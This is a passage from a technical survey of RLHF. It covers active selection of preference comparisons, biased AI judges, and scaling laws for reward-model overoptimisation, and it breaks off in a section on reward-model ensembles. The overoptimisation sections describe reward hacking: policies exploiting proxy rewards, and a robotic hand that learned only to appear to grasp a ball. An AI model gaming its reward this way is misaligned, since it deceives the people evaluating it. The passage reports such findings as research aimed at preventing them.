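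In the earlier example with four responses, P and Q differed only in whether they named a cause, and Q and R only in length. Suppose a developer can buy 100 labels on these two pairs. Buying 90 for P-Q and 10 for Q-R gives variances of about 0.04 for the weight on naming a cause and 0.51 for the weight on length. An even split, which is D-optimal here, gives 0.08 and 0.10. The developer can calculate these variances before collecting any labels, but needs a rough guess at the rewards to estimate the factor p(1 − p).

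Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these criteria consider how uncertain a reward gap is but ignore how far it is from zero. Suppose one gap is 3 ± 1 and another is 0.1 ± 0.3. The first is more uncertain, but its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun propose asking about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

which is −2 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. This favours near-ties, but only while they are poorly measured. A gap of 0.01 ± 0.02 scores just 0.01, so the rule doesn't keep asking about known close calls.

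For example, suppose there are 100 pairs, each depending on a different feature. The reward gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on uncertainty needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to get every sign right, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one. The new rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 labels.

Zhao and Jun's general guarantee is for a more elaborate algorithm, which works in rounds and drops a pair from its targets once its sign is clear. The leading term in the number of labels is proportional to

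ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing up the labels, of the largest variance/gap² over all pairs

Earlier guarantees for active preference learning were worst-case bounds, whereas ρ* depends on the specific problem and is small when the reward gaps are large. A lower bound shows that no method that works on all such problems can do much better. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper and lower bounds differ by a constant times about 1.2 if no reward gap exceeds 2, but by a constant times about 370 if gaps can reach 8.

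The full bound is much less encouraging than its leading term. With 10 features, 1,000 candidate pairs and 95% confidence, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives more than two million labels. The algorithm must also collect new labels at the end, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

Zhao and Jun want the reward model to order every pair of responses correctly, because a model that identifies only the best response may misjudge the rest. This aim also differs from training a good policy. A policy loses almost nothing by confusing two nearly equal responses, and those pairs take the most labels to order.

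### Optimism, and why it doesn't contradict pessimism

Optimism means scoring each response by the highest reward still plausible given the data, and asking about the response with the highest score. Suppose the plausible rewards for three answers to the tomato prompt are as follows.

| Response | Lowest plausible | Best estimate | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer that people have often judged | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
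| D, the useless spray | −4 | 10 | 12 |
| E, the rare excellent answer | 0 | 2 | 6 |

An optimistic method selects D for comparison first. Labellers reject D, and its highest plausible reward falls below that of A. The method then selects E, which labellers prefer to A. It would never select a response whose plausible rewards ran from −8 to 0, although a method based on information gain might.

A developer who had to release a policy before getting these answers should be pessimistic and choose A, because a bad policy affects every user and a fixed dataset contains nothing that would correct it. A bad question uses only one label, and the answer corrects the mistake that prompted the question. Uncertainty about a response is therefore a reason to ask about it, but also a reason not to rely on it. The correction depends on labellers recognising the spray as useless. If its confident tone convinces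 them, asking about D makes the error worse.

### XPO: optimism in one extra term

For a language model, nobody can list all the responses and their highest plausible rewards. Xie and colleagues get a similar effect by adding one term to the DPO loss. In each round, their algorithm, XPO, samples one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy. A labeller compares them, and the next policy minimises

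α × Σ log π(ỹ | x) + DPO loss

where the sum and the DPO loss both run over all comparisons so far. The first term is the bonus, weighted by α, which lowers the probability of responses that came from the reference policy. The probability has to go somewhere else, and the DPO loss limits where it can go.

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 99.9% of the time and E otherwise, and β is 0.1. If all the comparisons so far were between ordinary answers, they give no information about E. A policy whose implied reward for E equals that of an ordinary answer then has the same DPO loss as one whose implied reward for E is a point higher. But the first policy gives the ordinary answer a log probability of −0.001 and the second gives it −3.1. The bonus favours the lower value, so it selects the second policy. This policy samples E 96% of the time, and labellers soon compare E with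 an ordinary answer. If they prefer the ordinary answer, the policy's DPO loss rises and the next policy gives E less often.

Xie and colleagues prove that after T comparisons, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V + Rmax) × exp(2Rmax) × √(C × log|Π| / T)

ignoring constants and some logarithms. Here Rmax is the range of the reward, V limits how far the policies can depart from the reference policy, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. C is the coverability, which is the coverage under the best possible data distribution, where the coverage coefficients of the last section used the reference policy's. With two possible responses, C is at most 2 however rarely the reference policy gives one of them, so XPO avoids the exponential cost of online DPO.

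With k unrelated responses, however, C can be as large as k, because each one has to be tried. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the possible policies share a lot of structure. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex objective.

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using a preference model instead of human labellers. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. They caution that a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

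### Why large reward gaps are hard to measure

The factor exp(2Rmax) comes from the Bradley-Terry model, as does the exponential factor in the bounds for linear rewards. The weaker response wins about once in 3,000 comparisons at a reward gap of 8 and about once in 8,000 at a gap of 9, so a few hundred labels will almost certainly all favour the stronger response in both cases. Estimating a gap near 8 with a standard error of 1 takes about 3,000 labels, while a gap near 0 takes four.

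This matters because XPO compares the current policy's responses with those of the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy's typical response has a reward of 0, and two candidates have rewards of 4 and 8. The candidates would beat the typical response 98.2% and 99.97% of the time, so these comparisons hardly distinguish them. Against a response with a reward of 6, they would win 12% and 88% of the time.

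*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm called SE-POPO. It divides training into about R_max intervals. Within each interval, the second response comes from a fixed policy, the sampler. The policy produced by one interval becomes the sampler for the next. XPO's bonus makes it optimistic about rewards, while SE-POPO's makes it optimistic about the probability of beating the sampler, which can't exceed 1.

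The proof has two steps. First, while the sampler is far below the best response, the optimal policy beats it almost every time. Training gets close to this win rate, and a policy that wins much more than half the time must exceed the sampler's reward by at least a constant, so each interval raises the sampler's reward by at least that much. Second, once a response is no more than one point better than the sampler's, its reward falls short of the optimum by at most 20 × Rmax times the shortfall in its win rate. Labels measure win rates directly, so the exponential factor disappears.

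The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the optimum then grows as Rmax⁷/ε². For Rmax = 8, Rmax⁷ is about 2 million, far smaller than the corresponding factor for XPO, exp(4Rmax), which is about 8 × 10¹³. Both are still too large for a realistic labelling budget. The main proof assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features, and it requires β to shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

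Chen and colleagues tested the argument about samplers separately, using ordinary DPO. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate over the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy, and from 86.8% to 89.4% when one came from the starting model. This fits the theory, although each setup was run only once.

The full algorithm had only a small advantage on held-out prompts. Its win rate was 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO, as judged by the reward model that had also labelled the training data. The experiments used a simplified bonus because sampling new responses during each update was too slow. This simplified bonus encourages long answers, and SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's.

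### Comparing the responses that the bonus is about

A bonus is wasted if the resulting comparisons don't resolve the uncertainty it rewards. Li and Yan show two ways this can happen.

VPO, an algorithm similar to XPO, samples both responses from the current policy. Suppose the best of three answers has a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the bonus depends on how much better the others might be than the best one. If the best answer isn't in the first comparison, the policy shifts to the other two, because how they compare with the best is still unknown. But the labeller then compares those two with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the best. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, VPO stays at least half a point below the optimum for ½ × exp(Rmax/β) rounds. When Rmax/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

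The other problem affects XPO and a related algorithm, SELM. If the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible answer, two good answers both beat it every time, even when one is 2 points better than the other. The loss can persist for up to ½ × exp(Rmax) rounds. The proven loss is only at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64, so this result mainly shows that any bound for XPO must include exponential factors.

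To fix this, Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and also measure the bonus relative to the latest policy. The reference point then improves along with the policy, much as the sampler does in SE-POPO. Total regret over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential dependence on the other quantities. The exponent is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1, compared with 0.5 for earlier methods. They conjecture that removing the exponential factors makes some slowdown unavoidable.

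The proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of unrelated responses, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses. A language model has far too many possible responses for the bound to be a usable guarantee, so the result is more useful as guidance on which responses to compare.

### DEPO: a bonus from past comparisons

XPO and SE-POPO keep no record of which kinds of response people have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add one. Their method, DEPO, converts each response into 512 numbers by averaging and compressing the starting model's internal activations. As in optimal design, v is the difference between two responses, and the method maintains a matrix V = λI + Σ v vᵀ over past comparisons. The bonus treats the reward gap as if it were larger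 by

b = γ × √(vᵀV⁻¹v)

If λ = 1, the square root is 0.1 for a direction of length 1 after 99 comparisons along it, and 1 for an untested direction of the same length. An unfamiliar kind of difference therefore gets ten times the bonus of a familiar one.

Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound that depends on how diverse the comparisons are, measured by g, the least variation they provide in any direction. Their assumptions limit v to a length of 1, so with d features g can't exceed 1/d. The bound's √(dT/g) term is therefore at least d√T, the rate they prove without assuming any diversity, although they present the bound as an improvement when comparisons are diverse. The bound also contains a factor that is exponential in the size of the reward weights, so it doesn't keep SE-POPO's improvement for large rewards.

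The experimental results are more favourable. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same setup as Chen and colleagues, again with a reward model as the labeller. POPO is the routine that SE-POPO runs in each interval. The last column shows how evenly the comparisons covered the 512 dimensions, where 1 is perfectly even.

| Method, after three rounds | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Evenness of coverage |
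|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 36.1 | 0.73 |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2 | 0.75 |
| POPO | 73.2% | 40.1 | 0.77 |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6 | 0.81 |

The win rates have margins of about half a point, so DEPO's lead over POPO is modest, and it depends on tuning. Doubling the weight on the bonus cut DEPO's win rate to 72.4%, no better than DPO's. Zhang and colleagues also trained a coding model, using the results of running its programs as the labels. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 58.4% and 9.4% for the next best method.

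To save time, the tested version of DEPO computes the bonus only on pairs of responses that the policies have already sampled. A response they have never sampled gets no bonus of its own, so the experiments don't show that DEPO would find E.

### When an AI judge answers the questions

All these experiments used a model or a program as the labeller. Developers do the same when human labels are too expensive, and they often calibrate the AI judge against people first. If a judge is calibrated, people choose the left-hand response in 60% of the comparisons where the judge gives it a 60% chance.

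*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that active selection can undo a judge's calibration. Suppose the judge gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being preferred on both factual questions and requests for advice, while people choose it 50% of the time for facts and 70% for advice. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the judge is calibrated. But if factual questions are more informative under the selection rule and make up 90% of the comparisons, people would choose the longer answer only 52% of the time, while the judge's estimate would stay at 60%. A reward model trained on these labels would overvalue length, and more labels from the judge would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

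In general, the bias that reaches the reward model is

bias after selection = bias before selection + average of (ω − 1) × δ × v

where the average is over the original mix of comparisons, δ is the judge's probability minus people's, and ω is how many times more common selection makes a comparison. In the example, ω is 1.8 for factual questions and 0.2 for advice. The formula holds for any selection rule, and the extra term can also happen to cancel a bias that was already there. It doesn't say how often selection makes things worse in practice.

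Du and colleagues propose modelling the judge's deviations and choosing comparisons that help separate them from people's preferences. With one feature and one kind of deviation, the judge's labels retain a share 1 − c² of their apparent information about people, where c is the correlation between the feature and the deviation. If the judge favours long answers and nearly all the informative pairs differ in length, c might be 0.9, leaving only 19% of that information. Their method, NAOD, counts only the remaining information and gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy. It combines the judge's labels with a smaller set of human ones.

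Du and colleagues tested NAOD on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of anonymous models. Averaged over 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets, the policy's estimated regret was 29.1% lower with NAOD than with a design that ignored the overlap when choosing comparisons but fitted the reward in the same way. To use NAOD, a developer needs earlier comparisons labelled by both people and the judge to learn how the judge deviates. Du and colleagues show that errors in this step can make NAOD worse than the simpler design.

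## Simulated labellers: how far a learned reward can be optimised

Theory shows that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually make responses worse, but it doesn't predict how much optimisation this takes with a real reward model. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with their simulated labeller, and many later studies of overoptimisation follow their design.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

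The researchers used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these and kept the rest for testing. In most experiments the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. They optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and by reinforcement learning with PPO. They measured gold rewards in standard deviations and set the starting policy's average to 0.

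One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The gold reward is erratic for a single question, but its average over many questions rises smoothly, peaks and then falls.

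Two formulas fit these averages, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.

The square root arises because the best policy within K nats of the starting policy gains √(2K) if gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model is perfect. The reward then grows in proportion to d, with α at 1.41 and β at 0. Gao and colleagues attribute a real proxy's lower α to noise in its scores, and its positive β mostly to its failures on responses unlike its training data.

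For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α / (2β)

where the gain is α²/(4β). Take invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is the best of about 1,400 samples, and the gain there is 1.25. A better proxy with a β of 0.1 would double the gain to 2.5, but only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With a good enough proxy, a developer using best-of-n will run out of computing power before reaching the peak.

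The same calculation for reinforcement learning puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is sensitive to β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without this flaw, but they extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to existing data. The paper found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which limits the practical use of the result because a developer without a gold model sees only the proxy reward.

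Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and more to overoptimise. The amount that is safe for one method therefore can't be used to judge what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and a higher gold reward. In best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. The researchers interpreted the constants to mean that a larger proxy mainly made fewer mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

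More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. Averaged over sizes, proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for a reward model that gives every response the same score. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the exact figure may be specific to this setup.

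The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they tested only two sizes. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) complicates this. The experiments trained policies of four sizes to write stories, with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Against one type of 4-billion-parameter proxy, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Larger policies may find a reward model's weaknesses in fewer steps. The earlier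 finding concerned KL divergence, so the two results are compatible if KL divergence also grows faster in larger policies. In the 2022 experiments, however, it did not grow faster in the larger policy.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one, whatever its coefficient, did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance would have given the same gold reward. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at each distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. The researchers warn that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

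*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO against an ordinary proxy gave a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one. Early stopping would also improve a run that otherwise went past its peak, and comparing final policies can't separate the two effects, so this result isn't necessarily a contradiction.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests more directly whether distance from the starting policy is the right thing to control. With a KL penalty, the gold reward kept rising only while the policy stayed near its starting point. An alternative method, based on modelling which responses the reward model's training data supported, avoided overoptimisation at larger distances. This agrees with the theory of coverage, in which KL divergence is a poor measure of how much the reward model has to extrapolate.

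The choice of reference policy also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests periodically resetting the reference policy to the current policy. Each round multiplies the optimal probabilities by another exp(r/β), where β is now the KL coefficient. After i rounds, the optimum is therefore the same as for the original reference policy with a coefficient of β/i. Lowering the coefficient on that schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resetting the reference policy. Since the two methods have the same optimum, the difference must come from the route that training takes. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

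### An upper limit set by the number of comparisons

The formulas of 2022 describe how the gold reward depends on distance, but not how their constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes both:

gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, the largest average divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards.

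In the paper's model, p is the probability that a prompt makes any given response admissible, meaning a candidate answer. The stock of possible responses is fixed, and their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The developer chooses the comparisons without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come, and the starting policy contains no information about the rewards. A larger p means that more of the compared responses are relevant to a new prompt, so p stands in for how well the data generalise.

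Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01 and K is too large to matter.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL budget beyond which the limit stops rising | Equivalent best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.87 | 4.1 nats | n ≈ 165 |
| 300,000 | 4.17 | 8.7 nats | n ≈ 16,300 |
| 30 million | 5.16 | 13.3 nats | n ≈ 1.6 million |

The first hundredfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by 45%, and the second raises it by 24%. Nobody knows p in practice, so a developer can't calculate a budget from the formula. But once pM is large, each hundredfold increase in comparisons justifies about 4.6 more nats, whatever p is.

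The proof has two halves, one for K and one for M. The first compares the trained policy with the starting policy, using a standard inequality that holds for any quantity f:

average of f under the trained policy ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) under the starting policy)

Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive t. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its choices have normally distributed rewards and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

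gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). If a policy stays close to one that ignores the rewards, it can't do much better than the policy that ignores them.

For the second half, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, which is the most that any admissible response from the comparisons exceeds the mean by, or 0 if none does. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all those responses,

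average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms gives the same expression as before with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof. Neither half depends on how the developer fits the reward model or on whether the labels are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get within a constant factor of the upper limit by picking √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. With p fixed, that factor narrows to √2 as the number of comparisons and the KL budget grow. The guarantee is much weaker for realistic numbers. With p at 0.01, it applies only from 80,000 comparisons, and at 300,000 the guaranteed gain is at most about 0.13, compared with an upper limit of 4.17.

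The theorem limits the peak gold reward but doesn't predict the decline after it. The construction's proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, and optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the gold reward on average. Real proxies make errors that this ideal one doesn't, so Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow in step with log(pM), since faster growth risks overoptimisation.

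### Testing the limit

In their experiments, the gold model was an open reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena data, sampled 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts.

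With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes. Curves using √M and M instead of √(log M) explained 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively. The returns to more comparisons therefore diminish very quickly, and this held for every proxy size and labelling method in the study.

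The evidence for the exact shape, √(log M), is weaker. For the same proxy, log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit best-of-n slightly better than √(log M) did, at 95.4% against 95.1%. The two shapes are nearly indistinguishable between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where curves that agree at both ends never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They diverge slowly after that. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million comparisons, would add 59% of the improvement already measured under √(log M), and 74% under log M. With noise-free labels, √(log M) did fit better for the two larger proxies, by a statistically significant margin.

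The fits of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract are from the noise-free experiments. In the experiments with noisy labels, where about a third of the labels were reversed at random, the fits were between 94.7% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy data need more comparisons before the predicted pattern appears clearly.

A more serious difficulty is that they increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. The dataset of 600 comparisons covered two prompts, and the dataset of 300,000 covered a thousand. The improvement could therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts, as happens when labellers rank more responses to each, shouldn't expect the same curve.

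The researchers didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning either. They used best-of-n and also reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the optimum of KL-penalised training. Neither method can produce a response that the starting policy didn't sample, whereas PPO can gradually move towards responses that were initially too rare to appear.

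The link between theorem and experiment is also looser than the close fits suggest. Taken literally, the theorem allows no gain from responses that were never in a comparison. All the test prompts were new, so every gain came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through p. The fitted curve has a free intercept and slope, so it tests the shape of the relationship and not the limit itself. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined, although the fit was still good.

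Their results also make a sudden improvement near the threshold of 2,000 comparisons unlikely, because a smooth curve starting at 600 fits them so well. The newer pretrained models may need fewer examples to learn anything useful, in which case the threshold is specific to the GPT-3 proxies of 2022.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, using seven KL coefficients. Their substitute for a gold reward was the share of 256 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

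They compared three loss functions that depend on the margin, the difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected response. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing to widen it. IPO penalises the margin's squared distance from a fixed target, and SLiC stops widening a pair's margin once it is large enough.

For all three, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With weak KL penalties, the best results often came after training on a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and overoptimised less. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size had made little difference to overoptimisation. The two findings are consistent if overoptimisation depends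 on the size of the reward model, since in DPO the policy is also the reward model.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to show that the win rate rises and then falls, but hardly small enough to distinguish between similar curves.

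A probable cause is that the DPO loss, as Song and colleagues showed, doesn't stop probability from moving to responses absent from the data. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training moves it there, using a small network that made three choices in a row from three options each. They trained it on three example sequences and a single comparison. All three losses moved substantial probability to a few sequences that were not in the data, and the outcome varied between runs of DPO.

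One symptom of this, which later work calls likelihood displacement, is that the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable during training. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses isn't always harmful. The reference policy has usually learned to imitate them, so any policy that improves on it will tend to give them less often. In the summarisation experiments, the win rate rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only later. Shi, Land and colleagues looked for better warning signs and found indicators that reliably accompanied declining performance under several forms of regularisation (*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

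Researchers disagree about what causes overoptimisation in DPO. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) treats it as a statistical problem, in which the data cover too few of the responses the policy might give. It also proves that a common remedy, adding a term that rewards imitating good examples, isn't enough in general. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes overoptimisation to the implied reward not being normalised, so the loss doesn't account for unseen responses. The two explanations are closely related, since normalising over all responses matters because the data contain so few of them.

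Changing the divergence helps to some extent. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) presents SquaredPO, which degraded less than DPO over repeated passes through the data. The chosen responses still became less likely, but by less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. DPO scored slightly higher on standard benchmarks, although the researchers hadn't tuned SquaredPO.

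### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons could be optimised equally far, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. If this were generally true, developers could choose a reward model by its accuracy. But in the DPO experiments, among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward had no clear relation to the quality of the policy.

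Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch with generative reward models, which read two responses and write a verdict instead of scoring each one. Some of their proxies gave the verdict immediately and others reasoned first. At every size, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on pairs of human-written stories. Each policy was trained by online DPO, with a proxy judging pairs of the policy's own stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained on immediate verdicts reached a higher peak gold rating than the one trained with a reasoning proxy, and the margin was statistically clear in five.

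Even within one training run, the most accurate proxy wasn't the most useful. A reasoning proxy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The researchers trained the two types of proxy by different methods, so they can't say whether reasoning itself caused the harm. A likely factor is that accuracy on human-written stories poorly predicts accuracy on stories from a policy in training, but they had no reliable record of individual verdicts to test this.

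Larger proxies helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With immediate verdicts and a policy of 4 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter proxy gave the best results. Cutting the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold Elo rating from 357 to 1,122. Overoptimisation had evidently not yet outweighed the improvement in those runs, so a strong penalty only held the policy back.

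### What a gold model cannot represent

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The size difference gives the proxy something it can't learn perfectly, but it doesn't make the gold model behave like a group of people.

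A gold model gives each response a single score, but people disagree about which response is better. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers agreed only 66.9% of the time. Suppose 60% of gardeners want a short answer to a question and 40% want a detailed one. Labels from a gold model like the 2022 one would favour the short answer every time. Adding random noise, as Aouad and colleagues did, can reproduce the 60-40 split, but only by treating it as a small difference in quality, with a reward gap of 0.41. A policy that always gives the short answer then gets the highest possible gold reward, even though 40% of gardeners wanted a detailed one.

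Disagreement among labellers can also change the curve. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a system for simulating human feedback, compared simulated labellers with real ones. Training on human labels produced strong overoptimisation, which the simulation reproduced only when its labellers were made more variable. The effect was strongest when 13 different simulated annotators were combined with random errors. The 2022 experiments show that noise-free labels can still lead to overoptimisation if the proxy is small or is trained on too little data. But a simulation with one consistent labeller may show the gold reward peaking later than it would with human data.

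A gold model also leaves out fatigue. It gives a response the same score at the start of a dataset and at the end, whereas a person who has compared long answers all afternoon may start to skim and favour whichever looks more thorough. Random noise models this poorly because it averages out over many labels, while a reward model would learn the bias towards thorough-looking answers as a preference.

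Most importantly, the simulations omit errors that people share with the proxy. They detect overoptimisation only when the proxy and gold rewards diverge. Suppose the confident tone of response D persuades most labellers that the useless spray works. A gold model trained on their choices would score D highly, and so would any proxy trained on the gold model's labels. As the policy recommended the spray more often, both rewards would rise, and the simulation would record a success. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

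Gold models and proxies can also share errors that no person would make, because both are neural networks with similar training. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues came from the same Qwen3 family as its proxies and gave immediate verdicts, like the proxies that did best. It had learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but nobody had checked it on stories from an optimised policy. In one setting it gave high ratings to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line. A larger Qwen3 model preferred that policy's stories to those of a rival trained on a reasoning proxy on only 17 of 40 prompts. In a second setting the larger model agreed with the gold model's ranking on 25 of 40 prompts, and the combined result was too close to call.

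## Simulated labellers: retraining the reward model and choosing better questions

Researchers have also used gold models to test remedies for overoptimisation, including scoring each response with several reward models, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, and choosing which responses to compare.

### Several reward models instead of one

Suppose five reward models learn from the same comparisons but start from different random values. They will usually agree on familiar responses and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three rules for turning their scores into one reward:

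- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, which the paper calls worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which it calls uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose the five models score A, the good tomato answer, between 2.8 and 3.2. They disagree about D, the useless spray, scoring it 12, 8, 1, 0 and −1. The last column of the table shows what would happen if they all overrated D, with scores between 9 and 11.

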